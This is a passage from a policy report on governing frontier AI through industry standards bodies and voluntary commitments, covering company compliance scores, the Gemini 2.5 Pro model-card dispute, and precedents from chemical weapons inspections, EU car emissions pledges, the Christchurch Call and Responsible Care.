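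They are more cautious than Hassabis about certification. A model can change after a test, and benchmarks soon become too easy, so they would certify a company's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of certifying that a model has passed. This better reflects how little the tests can establish, but it has the same weakness as ISO/IEC 42001, which certifies a company's management and not its models.

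### From the White House to a private project

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan inside the government. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes an independent regulator that would answer to the SEC. The plan was meant to please AI companies tired of unpredictable interventions as well as banks worried about hackers. In July, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. Officials had not settled who would fund the regulator or what it would test.

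The plan got as far as a draft executive order, which failed to win enough support in the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese account of reporting by The Information, attributes the failure to opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before it would get further involved.

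OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea. Two days earlier, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, had accused the largest American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dispute is over "who writes them". Cohere competes with all three companies, which gives him an interest in the outcome but does not make his worry unreasonable. A large company can spread the cost of certification over far more customers than a small one can. Hassabis's plan partly addresses the problem by exempting models below the frontier and giving open-source developers a place on the board.

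*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) favoured independent standards and audits over a regulator that the White House would control. The project that emerged a week later had no government involvement. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies hoped to launch the body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

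According to 李, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors, and specify how companies should meet their earlier voluntary commitments. The last task could be the most useful to foreign governments, which have had to work out for themselves what phrases such as "appropriately transparent" require. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to do everything necessary.

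The possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and former AI or science officials from both the Trump and Biden administrations, though the companies had not yet approached all of them. The first round of evaluations would probably not cover Meta and many developers of open-weight models. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up in 2023, was sceptical of the idea and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding another organisation.

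Like FINRA, a self-regulatory organisation, the proposed authority would be funded by industry. Unlike FINRA, however, it could not require firms to join, and no government agency would check its decisions. Its founders could therefore change its rules or close it down if it became inconvenient.

Five days after The Information's report, the founders signed the White House accord, and Duball concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation for the main developers. The accord's signatories need outside auditors by the end of December, which could have given the authority a role. But the companies had not announced the authority's launch by early December, so they will probably have to choose their auditors before there is a common standard for certifying them.

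### Why other countries might accept the results

Hassabis describes an American body as a "starting point" for shared international standards. Aviation provides some support for this. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognise each other's airworthiness certificates if these meet common minimum standards, and further agreements spare manufacturers from repeating many tests abroad. These arrangements allowed airlines in China and Europe to fly Boeing aircraft that American officials had certified.

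Other countries still used their own judgement. China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the European Union followed on 12 March, and the FAA acted only on 13 March. European regulators then carried out their own review before letting the aircraft fly again. They had the engineers and the access to data to do this, but few governments have both for a frontier model.

The European Union has practical reasons to use an American body's results. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the same threshold as in Anthropic's proposal, so the EU and the United States could use one set of tests. Sharing tests would save companies money and give European officials evidence they might struggle to produce themselves. But those officials would need to see the methods and detailed results, because the Commission has to enforce European law itself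 and cannot leave that to a private American organisation.

Nguyen and colleagues expect the European Union, Britain, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to accept a body led by the United States, and recommend reserving seats for allied governments from the start. A seat would let a European official object to a weak test, but not necessarily see the result. In September, the White House asked companies to keep new models from Britain's testers, even though Britain is one of America's closest allies. To win Europe's trust, the United States would have to promise access that it could not withdraw at a few days' notice.

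China has much less reason to agree. If Hassabis's tests became compulsory, a Chinese developer that wanted American customers would have to submit its unreleased model to a body that works with the US National Laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. Amodei's coalition would withhold advanced chips from adversaries, though he hopes that the whole world will eventually join. According to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), a source told CNBC that Amodei had also asked the G7 leaders to leave China out of their cooperation on AI.

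China also wants to build a separate structure for governing AI, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Since 2023, Chinese law has required many public AI services to pass a security assessment before launch. China might offer to recognise American assessment results if the United States recognised Chinese ones, but the Chinese assessments cover political content as well as safety, so Washington would almost certainly refuse.

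International financial bodies offer a more promising precedent. China joined the Financial Action Task Force in 2007 and the Basel Committee in 2009, long after rich countries had founded them. Several governments had jointly run each body from the start, so China did not have to submit to another country's national regulator, and its banks gained from being trusted abroad. The AI equivalent would be a committee of governments that agreed on how to test models, with each country's institute running the tests. China might accept a method that its scientists had helped write and could repeat on Chinese models. The committee would still need companies' cooperation to apply the method to closed American models.

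Some governments and academics already want something broader than an American body. Stan reports that 21 countries and the European Union called on 22 September for international oversight of frontier AI. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Hall says Altman's forum would be better than leaving every country to improvise, but argues for a global agency instead.

Britain has chosen a more modest approach. In October the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out plans to work with companies and other governments' technical bodies on good practice that could later become formal standards. The institute is not asking for power to impose them, which avoids the argument over who should lead. An American authority, a European regulator or an ISO committee could find the methods useful.

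## Whether AI companies have kept their commitments

Britain's institute hopes that companies will adopt good practice without a law, and the White House accord depends on the same hope. How companies treated their earlier promises is the best guide to whether that is realistic. Researchers have scored companies on the 2023 White House commitments and checked which ones published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul. This research partly shows whether companies did what they promised, but it shows much less about whether they would have done the same without promising, or whether making the promise to several governments mattered.

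### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, presented at the AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society.

The researchers divided the eight promises into 30 indicators, using the White House's own wording. A company got one point or none for each indicator, depending on what it had published about itself by 31 December 2024. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording caused many of the disagreements. "Protecting children", for instance, could mean blocking abusive images or keeping young children away from chatbots.

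The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September. The first group's extra two months are unlikely to explain the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its ordinary business was closer to what the White House asked for. But Inflection, which was in the first group, scored 37%, the same as Adobe and Stability AI in the second.

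| Promise | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and similar signals | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on social risks | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Help with large problems | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The top score, for watermarking, is inflated because companies whose models make no images or sound automatically got full marks. The eight companies whose models do make them averaged 84%, which is still the highest score for any promise.

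Protection of model weights was the weakest area. The paper gives two averages for it because Palantir scores zero in the text but the full three points in the table. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

For a government trying to learn about models, the most important indicator is whether a company shares non-public information with governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored on it, because of their testing agreements with the US institute. The other 14 companies had promised to work towards such sharing, but there was no public evidence that any of them had a lasting arrangement. Google DeepMind and Microsoft have since signed agreements with CAISI, so the result would probably be better today.

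### How Google got one point out of three

Google's score for protecting model weights, one point out of three (33%), shows how the method works. Google got the point for limiting access to the weights, because one of its documents described controls that admit only staff with a business need. It got no point for cybersecurity, because the researchers found nothing about how it protected the weights of its Gemini models. It also got none for detecting disloyal staff, because the researchers found no clear sign of a programme that covered Gemini.

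Given its security staff, Google probably has some way to catch a disloyal employee. The two zeros show only that it had not published adequate evidence. Google had never promised to publish its security measures, and publishing too much detail could help a thief.

Google's point does not prove good conduct either, since Google wrote the document and nobody tested the controls. Small differences in wording can also decide a score. Cohere got no point for writing that only authorised employees who needed access could reach its cloud infrastructure, because access to the cloud is not the same as access to the weights.

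A company's silence is stronger evidence of a broken commitment when the company had promised to publish. In the sixth White House commitment, companies promised to report each significant new model's abilities, limits and safety tests. All 16 described their models' abilities, which also helps to sell them. Only five published safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard, and only five published the results of adversarial tests. Amazon, for example, described its red-teaming methods but not what the red teams found. A company could reply that its model was not powerful enough for the commitments to apply, but these omissions are still the study's best evidence of broken promises.

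Asking the companies directly has its own problems. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing documents about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave no credit for this because the promise meant sharing more than was already public. In December 2024, nearly a year and a half after Amazon signed the White House commitments, the Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, asked the company how it had kept them. A communications manager later replied that Amazon was still waiting for information because of staff absences and would answer the following week. Anthropic has a better system, a web page that lists each of its voluntary commitments and what it has done about it.

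### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The main Seoul promise is easier to check because each company had to publish a document by February 2025. About a month after the deadline, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the model-evaluation nonprofit METR, showed the following results for the original 16 signatories.

| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft) |
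| Something narrower published | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Four more companies signed after the summit. Of these, Magic and Nvidia had published frameworks, but 01.AI and MiniMax had not. This brought the total to 12 frameworks from 20 signatories.

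In December 2025, METR still listed the same 12 companies, though xAI had replaced its draft. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, still found no published framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai). Mistral, France's best-known developer, was therefore well over a year past the deadline set for the Paris summit. It has signed the European Union's code of practice, which requires companies to give a safety framework to the EU's AI Office, so European officials may be able to read a document that the other governments at Seoul cannot.

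Publishing a framework is only the first part of the promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says that a typical framework explains how the company will test for severe risks and respond with security measures, limits on use and internal accountability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

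These scores do not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments, because the companies never promised to manage risk as a nuclear power station does. They also do not measure conduct, since a company may do more or less than it writes down. But a company that adopted the best practices from across the 12 frameworks would score 54%, so the low scores are not just the result of an impossible standard.

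Under the Seoul text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies described many thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Stelling and colleagues concluded that such wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. On this point, most of the frameworks probably fall short of what the companies promised.

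Companies have also rewritten their safety frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's since September 2023. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. At the Seoul summit, all four had promised not to develop or release a model if they could not bring its risk below their threshold.

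The companies have a defence, because in AGORA's copy of the text, the clause that allows publicly explained changes of approach also covers this promise. If that defence is right, a company can keep the Seoul commitments while removing the part that would have burdened it most.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and announced that it beat rival models by wide margins, but did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports a model's safety tests. Two weeks later, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune (2025) that Google had promised such reports to the Biden administration and again under the G7's code. Google did not answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American institute had tested the model.

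Google said at the time that the release was experimental and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available. It published a short model card in mid-April and more detailed information at the end of the month.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google DeepMind in a letter of breaking the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, organised the letter and set out its case in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that outside testers, including UK AISI, had checked the model. It also confirmed that UK AISI had received the model only after the March release.

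The complaint makes three charges, some stronger than others. The first is that the report was late. Google did take weeks to publish it, but the Seoul text does not require a report on the day of release. Calling the model "experimental" is still a poor excuse for the delay, because the label did not make the model less dangerous and people outside the company could already use it.

Google is also accused of not letting the British institute test the model before release. Under the Seoul text, companies are to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and Britain has no right of access to an American company's model. Google may have fallen short of the expectations set at Bletchley, but it did not clearly break a promise made at Seoul.

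The charge about openness is the strongest. Google had promised to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing its models, "if at all". Even if no government had taken part, Google could have kept that promise by saying so in one sentence. It left a direct question about this unanswered in April and gave the timing of the British test only when journalists asked again in August.

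### Grades in 2026

The newest broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ (2.66) | B+ |
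| OpenAI | Yes | C (2.28) | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C (2.01) | B- |
| Meta | Yes | D+ (1.32) | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | D- (0.88) | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- (0.87) | D |
| xAI | Yes | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | No | F (0.47) | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | F (0.33) | D- |

The grades partly reflect the institute's own priorities. It campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and companies can gain credit for answering its survey or endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence. The individual findings are more useful than the grades. For example, OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. A few months later, Australia learned of the Medicare break-in from an email to a general mailbox.

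The index also shows how little outsiders can learn about whether companies have kept their promise to the White House to share information on risks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in 2025 to tell one another about weaknesses, threats and dangerous abilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that members had done so successfully. It did not identify the companies or the incidents, so outsiders cannot tell how many warnings they exchanged.

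### The first deadlines under the accord

It is too early to judge the 2026 White House accord. On the day of the signing, President Trump told reporters that he was already "seeing tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), but the companies had not yet had time to do anything under it. They did not set deadlines until 3 December, and the first is 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan. There is no public evidence yet that any of the six companies has met a deadline.

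This time, though, the Future of Life Institute's evidence provides a baseline, because it predates the accord and covers five of the six signatories, all but Nvidia. Its reviewers found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so a working team there by January would be a real change. They also urged Google DeepMind to introduce an independent audit and Meta to set up a way of auditing its safety framework. Anthropic's framework already included commitments to outside audits, so if the company announces an auditor in December, the accord may have affected only the timing.

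### Whether the companies would have acted anyway

In the White House study, Wang and colleagues scored the companies once, at the end of 2024. They had no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of companies that never signed. OpenAI's 83% could therefore be a result of its promises, or the company might have done the same things anyway.

The dates of the safety frameworks are better evidence. Three developers had already started doing what they promised in Seoul. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, eight months before the summit. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the summit.

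The other seven original signatories with frameworks published them only after promising to, several in the days just before the Paris summit. Competing companies are unlikely to have finished similar documents in the same week by chance, so the deadline almost certainly affected when they published. Some may have published only because of it, but that would be hard to prove without their internal records.

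New laws will make it harder to tell whether companies are keeping their voluntary commitments. The Future of Life Institute connects the fuller frameworks of 2026 with approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a company follows its framework more closely in 2027, it may be doing so more to avoid a fine than to keep the promises it made in Seoul. The voluntary commitments may still have helped, because lawmakers could write rules around documents that companies already had.

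### What the international setting added

None of these studies isolates the effect of making a promise to foreign governments. The Seoul text differed from the White House text in several ways, including a new requirement and a firm date. An American official could have set the same deadline for American companies, and it might have worked just as well.

The international setting probably mattered most for companies that had made no commitments to the White House. Seven of the original Seoul signatories were in this group, and three of them, Naver, G42 and xAI, published frameworks. The US government could easily have approached xAI directly. The international setting is more likely to have made a difference for Naver and G42, though their own governments might also have persuaded them.

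The Seoul commitments had less effect on the companies that ignored the deadline. Z.ai signed at Seoul and Alibaba Cloud did not, but two years later neither had published a framework, and their overall scores differed by 0.01. This gives no reason to think that signing changed what Z.ai did, though a comparison of two companies is weak evidence, especially since the institute's reviewers attribute both grades largely to Chinese regulation.

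The Gemini case is clearer evidence of a smaller effect. Because Google had made its promise to the British government among others, British parliamentarians could quote it and had a reason to demand an answer. They would have had less standing to do so if Google had made the promise only to the White House. Their letter put public pressure on Google in a country where no law requires the report, but they sent it four months after Google had published one.

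## What happened when governments linked other industries to international bodies

AI companies made their first joint promises less than four years ago. Chemical manufacturers, carmakers and social media companies have worked under comparable arrangements for longer, so there is more evidence of what happens after companies sign them.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Carmakers' CO2 agreement | Christchurch Call |
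|---|---|---|---|
| Who brokered it | National governments, which turned a treaty into duties for companies | The European Commission | New Zealand and France |
| What companies had to do | Declare certain chemicals and admit inspectors, by law | Reduce new cars' average emissions to 140 grams per kilometre | Stop terrorist videos from spreading online |
| Who checked | International inspectors | EU governments, using official test results | No outside inspector |
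| What happened | Almost 4,900 industry inspections, but Syria hid weapons | About 154 grams in 2008, then a binding limit | Faster emergency responses, but copies still spread |

### The inspection of an American chemical plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans all chemical weapons. It also covers ordinary industry, because some ingredients of pesticides, inks and plastics can be turned into weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, runs the inspections. Its 193 members are states, so an American company's duties come from American law. According to the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006), a 1998 act of Congress lets the government demand declarations from companies and give OPCW inspectors access to their sites.

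A plant in Ohio might make 40 tonnes a year of an ink solvent that can also be used to make mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists such chemicals in Schedule 2, between warfare agents with almost no peaceful use (Schedule 1) and chemicals that pose some risk but that industry makes in bulk (Schedule 3). For most Schedule 2 chemicals, a plant that handles more than 10 tonnes a year is open to inspection.

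Each year, US chemical plants covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention send declarations to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, and the US government passes them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). BIS had forwarded about 7,400 declarations and amendments by February 2006.

If the OPCW picks the Ohio plant, it must give the US government at least 48 hours' notice before its team arrives. Under BIS's *Part 716*, the American rules for these visits, the State Department then sends the plant written notice, normally within six hours, and BIS asks whether the plant consents. If the plant has not agreed within four hours, BIS applies for a warrant. American officials will come early to help the plant prepare, at no charge.

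A team led by BIS escorts the inspectors throughout. After a briefing of up to three hours, the inspectors have 96 hours to tour the plant, interview staff, read records and, if necessary, take samples. If they ask to enter a building that seems to have nothing to do with the solvent, the leader of the American team decides whether the request is reasonable.

Much of the work is bookkeeping. Suppose each tonne of solvent takes 0.7 tonnes of a raw material. A plant that declared 40 tonnes of solvent should have used 28 tonnes of the raw material. If its delivery records show 42 tonnes, the inspectors will ask about the other 14, which would have been enough for another 20 tonnes of solvent.

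The inspectors write down what they found and go through it with the plant and the American escorts before leaving. They do not pass or fail the plant, according to BIS's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*. The OPCW sends its final report to the US government about two weeks after the team gets home, and BIS tells the plant what to correct.

### How the plant protects its secrets

Inspectors who check what a plant produces may also learn its production methods. The handbook therefore advises companies to cover sensitive equipment, black out unrelated parts of documents, log off computers and plan routes that avoid secret processes. The company has to identify its own secrets, because the escorts will not treat information as confidential unless told that it is. Laboratories normally test samples only for undeclared chemicals on the treaty's lists.

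Under BIS's *Part 718*, the US government marks a plant's confidential information "protected" or "highly protected", which limits who can read it at the OPCW. Inspectors must keep any confidential information they learn secret during their employment and for five years afterwards. The public cannot obtain it through a freedom of information request unless officials decide that disclosure is in the national interest.

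The treaty's inspection rules are public, so plant managers and critics of the treaty can look up how much notice inspectors must give and who settles disputes over access. By contrast, the US government has not published its 2026 framework on testing AI models.

### Why the industry association supported the treaty

The Chemical Manufacturers Association represented companies with more than 90% of American capacity to produce basic chemicals. Its president, Fred Webber, supported the Chemical Weapons Convention at a Senate hearing in April 1997 (U.S. Senate, *Chemical Weapons Convention*). He said the industry had worried early on about its secrets, so it had helped draft the inspection rules. The association also tested the rules in seven trial inspections, according to a White House fact sheet (Federation of American Scientists, *Industry, business support CWC*).

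The companies had a commercial reason too. The treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined, so American companies would have lost customers if the United States had stayed out. Webber estimated that $500 million to $600 million in trade a year was at risk. The committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, pointed out that the association had earlier given $600 million for exports alone, and Webber admitted that that figure should have covered imports as well. The estimate was shaky, but refusal would clearly have cost the companies business even without the threat of a new law, unlike in the bargaining model for AI commitments.

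Some smaller companies stood to lose more from inspections. Dixie Chemical made specialised products by methods it had developed itself, and its representative told the senators that an inspector could learn the temperature, pressure and catalyst by watching a reactor. Makers of bulk chemicals had fewer secrets to protect because they could often buy one another's methods. Sterling Chemicals expected to spend at least $200,000 preparing for and completing an inspection, yet its vice chairman had just signed the association's letter endorsing the treaty.

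Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, raised the most serious objection. In trial inspections, scientists had worked out classified details of rocket fuel from soil and water collected outside the buildings. Bailey thought a spy among the inspectors would be almost impossible to catch.

After the hundredth inspection of American industry, BIS (2008) announced that no company had reported losing confidential information. Bailey could still be right, since a company may never notice a skilled theft. She was also worried mainly about challenge inspections, which no country has ever requested. In these, one country accuses another of cheating and can demand access to almost any site.

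### What the inspections found

OPCW inspectors had inspected industrial sites 4,891 times by the end of August 2025, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025). In its report for 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 200 such inspections. Eleven raised issues that needed further attention, and inspectors recommended adding information to declarations after 108. They took samples only six times.

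Trade records were less reliable. Exporting and importing countries declared 807 large shipments of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals for 2023, but their records did not match for 567 of them. Most of the mismatches are probably clerical, but they would make it harder to notice a shipment diverted to a weapons programme.

The inspections are also infrequent. In 2024 the OPCW visited 18% of the Schedule 2 sites open to inspection and 3% of the ordinary organic chemical plants. At those rates the Ohio plant would see inspectors once every five or six years, and an ordinary plant about once every 30.

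The worst failure was in Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. Syria amended its declaration 20 times, but the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could never confirm that it was complete. The OPCW also found that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons after the country joined. The OPCW receives declarations through national governments, which works badly when the government itself is hiding weapons. The treaty's remedy is a challenge inspection, which a country can't refuse and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop. But another government has to request the inspection, and no government requested one in Syria.

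The United States has limited its exposure to international inspections. The 1998 act lets the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, and inspectors may not send samples to laboratories abroad. The OPCW did not receive American companies' first declarations until March 2000, almost three years after the treaty took effect, because Congress and the agencies had to write the domestic rules first.

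### The European carmakers' promise

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, down from about 185 grams in 1995. The Japanese and Korean associations accepted the same target in 1999, with a deadline of 2009 (Council of the European Union, 2008). The Commission could make this request of Toyota and Hyundai without another government's help because both companies wanted to sell cars in Europe.

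ACEA's board adopted the promise, the Commission responded with a formal recommendation, and the two exchanged letters. None of this legally bound the carmakers. The CORDIS notice *ACEA commitment in compliance with competition rules* reports that the Commission also had to approve the arrangement under competition law, because rivals were agreeing on something that affected their products. AI companies that want to coordinate a slowdown face a similar problem in the United States, but the Commission could both negotiate the carmakers' agreement and approve it.

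The main strength of the promise was its numerical target. The European Commission required the figures to come from the EU's official laboratory test, in which instruments measure a car's exhaust as it runs on rollers through a set pattern of speeds. Governments already knew how many cars of each model people bought, so they could calculate the average. According to the World Resources Institute's *Transparency Issues with ACEA Agreement*, the Commission was expected to regulate if the industry missed the target.

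The carmakers reached an interim goal for 2003 and then fell behind. Around that time, an unnamed Commission source predicted an average of 145 to 148 grams in 2008 (Just Auto's *Cars won't make '08 CO2 goal*). New cars from all manufacturers averaged about 154 grams that year, so the industry had made roughly 70% of the promised reduction. Part of that reduction came from buyers switching to diesel cars, which emit less carbon dioxide but more of some other pollutants. Nobody knows how much of it would have happened without the promise.

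The target applied to the industry as a whole, which encouraged free riding. A maker of heavy luxury cars could rely on makers of small cars to lower the average, and no company had broken its own promise when the group missed the target. The World Resources Institute complained that investors could not see how the costs would fall on each company.

In April 2009 the EU adopted a binding regulation that set a fleet average for new cars of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre, phased in between 2012 and 2015. Each manufacturer had its own limit based on the weight of its cars. From 2019 the penalty was €95 per gram per car, so a company that sold a million cars and exceeded its limit by five grams would owe €475 million. The average fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years early, and to about 120 in 2015. Emissions fell by about 2.5 grams a year between 1995 and 2008, and by almost five a year over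 the next seven years. The recession and government incentives for cleaner cars may have contributed, but the faster decline suggests that the regulation helped.

Official test results, however, became a worse guide to emissions on the road. In *From Laboratory to Road* (2016), the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared the laboratory figures with drivers' actual fuel use. New cars emitted about 9% more than their official figures in 2001 and 42% more in 2015. Corrected for this gap, average emissions fell by only 8% over those years, from about 185 grams to 170, while the official average fell by 30%. Carmakers had learned to do well in the test, and fines gave them a stronger reason to do so.

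### The Christchurch Call

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. In the next 24 hours Facebook removed or blocked 1.5 million copies of the video. New Zealand, with about five million people, had little leverage of its own over an American technology company. Its prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, joined with President Emmanuel Macron of France, which chaired the G7 that year.

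New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call in Paris two months after the 2019 attack on two Christchurch mosques. Seventeen governments, the European Commission and eight online services supported it, including Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter. The companies promised to prevent people from uploading terrorist and violent extremist content, reduce the risks of live broadcasts, review how their algorithms steer users towards such material, and report publicly on their work. The text also asked them to respect human rights and free expression.

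The Trump administration supported the general aim of the Christchurch Call but declined to join, citing freedom of speech. The United States joined under the Biden administration in May 2021, two years after the American companies had made their promises to foreign governments. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did much the same as those companies when they signed the Paris Call on AI in November 2026.

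The clearest result was a change in the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded in 2017 to share digital fingerprints of terrorist videos. A company that finds such a video can add its fingerprint to a common database, so other companies can recognise copies without being sent the video. After the Christchurch Call, the forum became a separate organisation with its own staff, a director from outside the companies, and an advisory committee of governments, academics and civil society groups. The founding companies kept control of its governing board.

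The forum also adopted an emergency procedure for sharing fingerprints quickly and keeping governments informed during an attack. It first used the procedure in October 2019, when a gunman broadcast an attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany.

When a gunman broadcast his attack in Buffalo, New York, live in May 2022, Amazon's streaming service Twitch stopped the stream within two minutes of the first shots, whereas the Christchurch broadcast had run for 17 minutes. But someone had saved a copy, which drew more than three million views on Streamable, a smaller site, before the site removed it. Two attacks on different services can't show how much of the improvement was due to the Call.

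Official evaluation has been weak. New Zealand and France reviewed progress in 2021 but relied largely on supporters' reports about themselves. Outsiders could see that the forum had a new director and an emergency procedure, but could not measure whether algorithms were leading fewer people to extremist material. Human Rights Watch and other groups also warned in 2020 that governments might use the forum to get lawful speech removed without going to court.

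Governments relied on laws as well as the promises. In April 2019, Australia made it a crime for online services to leave such videos up, and since 2022 an EU regulation has required services to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the Call from that of the laws.

### Responsible Care, a programme without a broker

Canadian chemical companies started Responsible Care in 1985, soon after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American association that later backed the weapons treaty adopted the programme in 1988. Members had to accept its principles and follow codes on pollution, plant safety and transport. No government negotiated these terms, and for more than a decade the programme did not require outside checks on whether members followed them.

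Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared the toxic emissions of the association's members with those of other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. It used the figures that American plants must report to the federal government and allowed for differences such as size and type of production. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. The programme also included a disproportionate number of heavy polluters.

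King and Lenox attributed this result to the programme's lack of real penalties. A company could enjoy the reputation of membership without paying for cleaner plants, and the association had not expelled anyone for breaking the codes. A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), used different methods and found that membership increased a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants of non-members. The association has since required members to obtain outside certification.

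Many Responsible Care companies also admitted international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a voluntary culture in the industry can't explain the difference between the two systems. They dealt with different problems, but only the treaty was backed by law. Researchers could judge Responsible Care because a separate law required both members and non-members to publish their emissions. Nobody could do a similar study of the White House AI commitments, because companies that never signed them do not have to publish comparable safety data.

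### What carries over to AI

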